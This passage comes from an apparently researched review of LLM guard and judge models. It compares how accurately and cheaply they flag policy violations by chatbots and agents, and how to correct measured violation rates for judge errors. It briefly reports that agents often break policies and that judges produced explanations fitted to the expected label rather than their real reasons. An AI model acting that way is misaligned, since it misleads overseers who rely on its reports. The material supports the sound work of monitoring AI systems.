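The early-warning results are also less impressive than they look. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0 percent accurate after one action and 81.9 percent after five. Accuracy was probably higher after one action because few violations had happened by then, although Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals the agent's intention. Llama 3.2 3B misses most violations in the full records, yet it was 90.9 percent accurate after one action and 56.9 percent after five. In a simulation where the guard could block actions, the share of tasks that an agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2 to 16.3 percent.

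### Written rules, past decisions and quoted passages

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared moderating from written rules with moderating from earlier decisions, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers labeled themselves. Models received either the platform's policy, about 3,000 words long, or ten typical posts for each label.

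On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22, mostly because it missed harmful posts. Only 2.7 percent of the random posts, about 27, were harmful, so a few posts could change these scores noticeably. The examples made Gemini almost three times as expensive to run and made Gemma 4, an open model, more than six times slower.

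Models judged better when the written policy was more detailed. Given only label names and short definitions, they flagged far too many posts. Adding each label's exact scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Two specialized guard models did worse than the general models they were built from, even with the full policy in the prompt. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24, while its base model scored 0.44.

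Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to quote the passages that supported their decisions. Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, tended to cite the same rules when they reached the same decision (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). In a typical disagreement, Gemma labeled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited an exception.

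The models may have disagreed because they relied on different rules, or because each decided first and then looked for a supporting passage. Both would produce the same pattern. To tell which happened, the researchers would have to remove the cited passage and see whether the decision changed. This check is worth running because the guard LPG usually named the right rule in the crossed cases and still flagged behavior that the rule allowed. Liu and colleagues at Meta also saw judges produce explanations fitted to the expected label during training. The quoted passages are still useful to whoever maintains the policy because they show where two readers could reasonably differ.

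### The missing comparison with entailment models

None of these seven studies reports results for an entailment cross-encoder, so they can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing one over a reasoning judge. PolicyGuard-4B suggests that a small model with labeled data doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but it is still about ten times the size of a large entailment model. BTZSC compares entailment models with language models, but it covers topics and emotions, not policies.

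SafePyramid's L0 would suit the comparison, because many of its rules are easy to rewrite as factual statements. "Chatbot must not provide instructions for scraping voice recordings" becomes "The chatbot provides instructions for scraping voice recordings", with the conversation as the premise. The cross-encoder would need an input limit long enough for a conversation of about 13 turns. Extra reasoning effort barely helped GPT-5.5 on L0, so an entailment model has the best chance of competing there. On L1, a developer would also have to write code for the exceptions and conditions.

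### What reasoning costs

Nemotron takes about 33 milliseconds per custom-policy check without reasoning. AdaGuard, which is about the same size, takes 2.6 seconds without reasoning because it still writes a separate verdict for every policy. The two ran on different hardware, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer should shorten the output before looking for a smaller model. Reasoning adds another nine seconds to AdaGuard's time, which is too long to delay a chat reply but acceptable for reviewing logs afterward.

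Checking all 4,000 Bluesky posts with Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, a service with a million replies a day would pay about $12,000 a day. Many of the posts include images, so checking text alone would be cheaper.

### Passing uncertain cases to a slower judge

The usual compromise is to let a fast judge decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a reasoning judge. *AdaGuard* describes an earlier guard, SingGuard, that does this within one model by reasoning only when its confidence is low. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are violations and the fast judge scores them as follows.

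| Fast judge's score | Violations | Compliant replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 98 | Flagged at once |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 40 | 882 | Sent to the reasoning judge |
| Below 0.1 | 40 | 8,820 | Passed at once |

The reasoning judge sees only 922 replies, about 9 percent. If it catches 90 percent of the violations it sees, the recall of the whole system is

$$R = h + u\,r = 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.78$$

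where $h$ is the share of violations that the fast judge flags at once, $u$ the share it passes on, and $r$ the reasoning judge's recall. Even a perfect reasoning judge would raise this only to 0.80, because it never sees the 40 violations that the fast judge confidently cleared. The same reasoning judge would find 90 percent if it read every reply, at roughly eleven times the cost.

Sending more cases to the slower judge helps only if the missed violations have scores near the cutoff, and many probably don't. An entailment model that relies on shared words could give "Most adults take 20 mg once a day" a score of 0.02 for stating a drug dose. To catch it, the developer would have to send almost every reply to the slower judge. AdaGuard's automatic mode has a related weakness, because it skips the reasoning whenever the guard wrongly classifies a policy as easy to apply.

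Confidence is an even worse guide if the first judge itself reasons. Liu and colleagues found that by the time their judges output a label, the reasoning had usually already stated the conclusion, so the label's probability was close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. They had the judge reason several times and averaged the results:

$$\hat{P}(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{violation} \mid \text{reasoning}_i)$$

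If four runs give 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99, their average is about 0.75, which correctly reflects some doubt. Most of the benefit came from about the first four runs, but four runs take four times as much compute as one. On a different task, the judge gave a first decision, answered a few smaller questions about the evidence, and then decided again. At a threshold where 90 percent of flags were correct, this raised the share of violations caught from 5 to 59 percent.

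A developer can avoid depending on the fast judge's confidence by choosing a judge for each rule. Rules with numeric limits, exceptions or running totals would always go to the reasoning judge, and a rule such as "do not state a dose" would stay with the fast one. This fits the results from the crossed cases and SafePyramid, where reasoning helped most with rules that take several steps to apply. This approach would still miss violations of the simple rules when the fast judge is confident but wrong, and it saves little money if most of a company's rules have exceptions.

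## How do a judge's errors distort a measured violation rate?

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1 percent of its replies. A judge catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the compliant replies. In 10,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All replies | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

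The judge flags 5.85 percent of replies, almost six times the true violation rate, and only about 15 percent of its flags are right (90 of 585). Compliant replies are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

### Three uses of a verdict

How much this matters depends on whether the company uses the verdicts to block replies, to choose replies for human review, or to estimate how often its system breaks the rule.

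A judge that blocks replies has to be right about each one. In the example, it lets 10 violations reach users and blocks 495 harmless replies. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls the first problem residual risk and the second usability loss. Usability loss can be large. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. One guard wrongly flagged 26.76 percent of harmless tasks when it checked the agent's plans. The agent completed 45.15 percent of the harmless tasks with the guard and 61.87 percent without it.

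For human review, the judge only has to rank violations near the top. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it reflects the order of the whole list and reviewers read only the top. Sadhu and colleagues built an activation detector with an AUROC of 0.952, but catching 95 percent of violations meant wrongly flagging 12 to 28 percent of compliant cases, depending on how they set the threshold. At 12 percent, reviewers of the 10,000 replies above would read 1,188 false alarms to find 95 violations.

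An estimate of the violation rate can be right even when many verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error can cancel. A judge that misses 10 violations and wrongly flags 10 compliant replies gets the rate exactly right. Conversely, if 1 percent of replies are violations, a judge that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate but estimates the rate as zero. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) therefore score filtering by how often the judge and people make the same decision, and estimation by the difference between the judge's rate and the human one.

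### Correcting for known error rates

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of compliant replies that the judge passes. If $\theta$ is the true violation rate, the flagged rate is

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

In the example this is $0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 0.0585$. Solving for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

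$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0585 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.0085}{0.85} = 0.01$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

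The flagged rate can also be too low. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) reports results for a GPT-4.1 judge on 150 records of AI agents' actions that people had labeled. The judge flagged 41 records, 39 of them correctly, and missed 22 unsafe ones. It therefore flagged 27 percent of the records, although people had labeled 41 percent unsafe. That test set was full of attacks, and the same judge could overstate harm on ordinary traffic. If its error rates stayed the same and the system it checked was unsafe only 1 percent of the time, it would flag 2.9 percent. Its false alarms outnumber its missed violations only when the true rate is below about 6 percent.

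### When the error rates change

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in use as it did when somebody measured them. Suppose the judge now wrongly flags 8 percent of compliant replies, but the company still assumes 5 percent. The flagged rate rises to $0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.99 = 0.0882$, and the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{0.0882 + 0.95 - 1}{0.85} \approx 0.045$$

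The company would report a violation rate of 4.5 percent even though the true rate is still 1 percent. If the false-flag rate had instead fallen to 3 percent, the formula would give −1.3 percent, which the company would presumably report as zero. Changes in sensitivity matter much less when violations are rare. If the judge caught only 70 percent of violations instead of 90 percent, the estimate would fall from 1 percent to 0.76 percent.

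Shortcuts make a change like this likely, because a judge that relies on a cue raises more false alarms when the cue becomes more common. Suppose a judge checks the rule against stating a drug dose. It wrongly flags 20 percent of compliant replies about medicines, which share words with the rule, and 2 percent of other compliant replies. If a sixth of the compliant replies are about medicines, the overall false-flag rate is 5 percent. If the company then adds a medication reminder and that share rises to a third, the rate rises to 8 percent, although the judge hasn't changed and the chatbot breaks the rule no more often.

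Measured differences between kinds of text can be much larger than this. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68 percent of harmless tasks when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.39 percent when it checked the agent's plan. The paper suggests that the action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. Sadhu and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary harmless requests but 75.1 percent of harmless prompts written to look harmful.

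A developer who knows which subjects cause false alarms can measure the judge's error rates separately for each subject, correct the measured violation rate in each part of the traffic, and combine the results. This takes more labels, and it doesn't help with cues that nobody has noticed.

### Calibration and thresholds

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among the replies to which it gives a 0.8 probability of violation, 80 percent should be violations. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

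$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in group $m$, and $N$ is the total. If a judge were 95 percent confident in every verdict but right only 80 percent of the time, its ECE would be 15 percent.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Even the best one had an average calibration error of 11.4 percent on replies, and many of the guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90 percent confidence. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If two labels have raw scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 without scaling and 0.88 with $T = 2$. On replies, temperature scaling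 lowered the average calibration error of eight of the nine guards, though by 3.3 points at most. It never changes which label scores higher, so a judge that picks the likelier label makes the same mistakes as before.

Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set in which half the replies are violations, so that replies scored 0.9 include nine violations for every compliant reply. In traffic with 1 percent violations, there are 99 compliant replies for every violation. Replies scored 0.9 then include nine violations for every 99 compliant replies, so the probability that one is a violation is about 8 percent.

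If the judge's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold for blocking depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If letting a violation through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless reply, the judge should block whenever the probability of a violation exceeds $1/(1+19) = 0.05$. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, so Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. For human review, the number of replies that people have time to read sets the threshold.

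A threshold that works in one domain can fail in another because the scores of compliant replies shift. Sadhu and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of compliant cases in one domain, then used it in another. The median false-flag rate was 7 percent, but the rate was at least 26 percent in the worst one in twenty combinations. The detector still ranked cases almost as well in the new domain, with an AUROC of 0.943, so it mainly needed a new threshold. Setting one requires labeled cases from the new domain.

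### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

A company doesn't know its judge's exact error rates and has to estimate them from replies that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it is

$$\hat\theta \pm \frac{1.96}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}}$$

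where $\hat\theta$ is the corrected rate, $\hat p$ the flagged rate among $n$ judged replies, $\hat q_0$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ compliant replies, and $\hat q_1$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ violations.

Suppose the judge from the opening example checks 10,000 replies, and people label 400 other compliant replies and 100 other violations. The three terms under the root are then about 0.0000055, 0.000116 and 0.0000001. The interval is 1 percent plus or minus 2.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3.5 percent. (With the adjustments, which add a few imaginary cases to each sample, it is 0 to 3.3 percent.)

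The middle term, uncertainty about the false-flag rate, makes up 95 percent of the total, so labeling more compliant replies is the only way to narrow the interval much. Labeling more violations, or having the judge check a million replies instead of 10,000, would barely change it. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample, with about ten labels of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

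The company might do better without the judge. If people labeled 500 randomly chosen replies and counted the violations, the margin of error would be only about 0.9 percentage points. A margin of half a point would require about 1,500 random replies, compared with about 10,000 labeled compliant replies to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge is more precise than human labeling alone with the same number of labels. At a violation rate of 1 percent, this judge would need a false-flag rate below about 0.7 percent to meet that condition. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time on both violations and compliant replies meets it only if the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent.

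The alternative is to start from the human labels and use the judge only to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests one such method, PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the violation rate that people found in a labeled sample, and the bracket is the judge's flag rate on all replies minus its flag rate on that sample. Suppose people find violations in 1.2 percent of a random sample, and the judge flags 6.5 percent of the sample but 5.85 percent of all replies. The sample probably has a slightly higher violation rate than the full set of replies, so the method lowers the estimate. It chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the estimate's uncertainty, which here gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.15 and an estimate of 1.1 percent. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the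 estimate approaches $\bar Y$.

With this judge, the gain is only about the same as from adding 15 percent more labels. The method also needs a labeled sample that resembles the current traffic, but Rogan and Gladen's correction can use labels from a period with more or fewer violations if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### Comparing two systems

A judge's errors do not necessarily cancel when it compares two systems. If its error rates are the same for both, the errors at most shrink the measured difference in violation rates. But the error rates may differ if the systems write differently.

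Suppose a judge checks each sentence separately and flags a reply if it flags any sentence. It has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each sentence, independently, and catches 90 percent of violations. System A writes 3 sentences per reply and system B writes 12. The chance of a false flag on a compliant reply is then $1 - 0.99^3$, about 3 percent, for A and $1 - 0.99^{12}$, about 11 percent, for B.

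| | System A (short replies) | System B (long replies) |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 2.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Flagged rate | 4.7 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 2.0 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 2.0 percent | 1.0 percent |

System B breaks the rule half as often as system A, but the judge's errors make B appear to break it more than twice as often. Correcting both measured rates with the judge's error rates on A makes B's violation rate look five times as high as A's.

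Length has a similar effect on some real detectors. *TRACE* (2026) tested two that check a reply as the model writes it. On one dataset, most of their false alarms were in the longest fifth of the safe replies. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording also swayed most of its judges when they compared the safety of two replies, and that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to sway.

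A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. Yet the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. The paper also describes a real case in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

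Fiedler shows that a correction can go badly wrong when it uses one set of error rates for two systems. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and the correction amplified that difference. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J), so the worse the judge, the more it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. Using each model's own error rates removed the false finding that Gemma was significantly behind, but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

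*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's, and that changing the threshold doesn't fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. If a judge was used to guide a system's training, comparing the system before and after training requires a different judge, because the first is no longer an independent measure.

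### The labels behind a stated rate

People need to label about 1,500 random replies to support a claim that a system breaks a rule in about 1 percent of its replies, give or take half a percentage point. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent, they need to label at least 300, and 300 is enough only if none is a violation. These figures apply to one system and one period. They also assume that the replies are independent, so ten near-copies of one conversation count as little more than one.

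A company that labels equal numbers of flagged and passed replies has to weight the results for each group by its share of the traffic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labeled 100 replies that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The judge was right 93 percent of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful replies that it had passed. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates. But if the judge flagged 5 percent of all replies and 13 percent of those it passed were harmful, the true rate would be $0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.13$, or about 17 percent.

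One random sample can give an overall rate, but separate rates for 50 rules require 50 samples of that size. Anyone correcting a judge's figures should also measure its false-flag rate separately for the kinds of compliant reply it is most likely to flag wrongly, such as long replies, refusals that name the forbidden subject, and quotations. If the judge flags none of 300 compliant replies of one kind, its false-flag rate for that kind is probably below 1 percent.

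A correction based on the judge's error rates under one policy may not hold after the policy changes. If a company starts to allow general information about doses and its judge keeps flagging it, those flags become false alarms and the old correction no longer applies. Rule-swapped pairs test for this directly. If a judge gets both verdicts right on 95 of 100 such pairs, its true success rate on pairs of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 percent. The pairs should be left out of the violation rate estimate because they don't show how often real replies break the rule.
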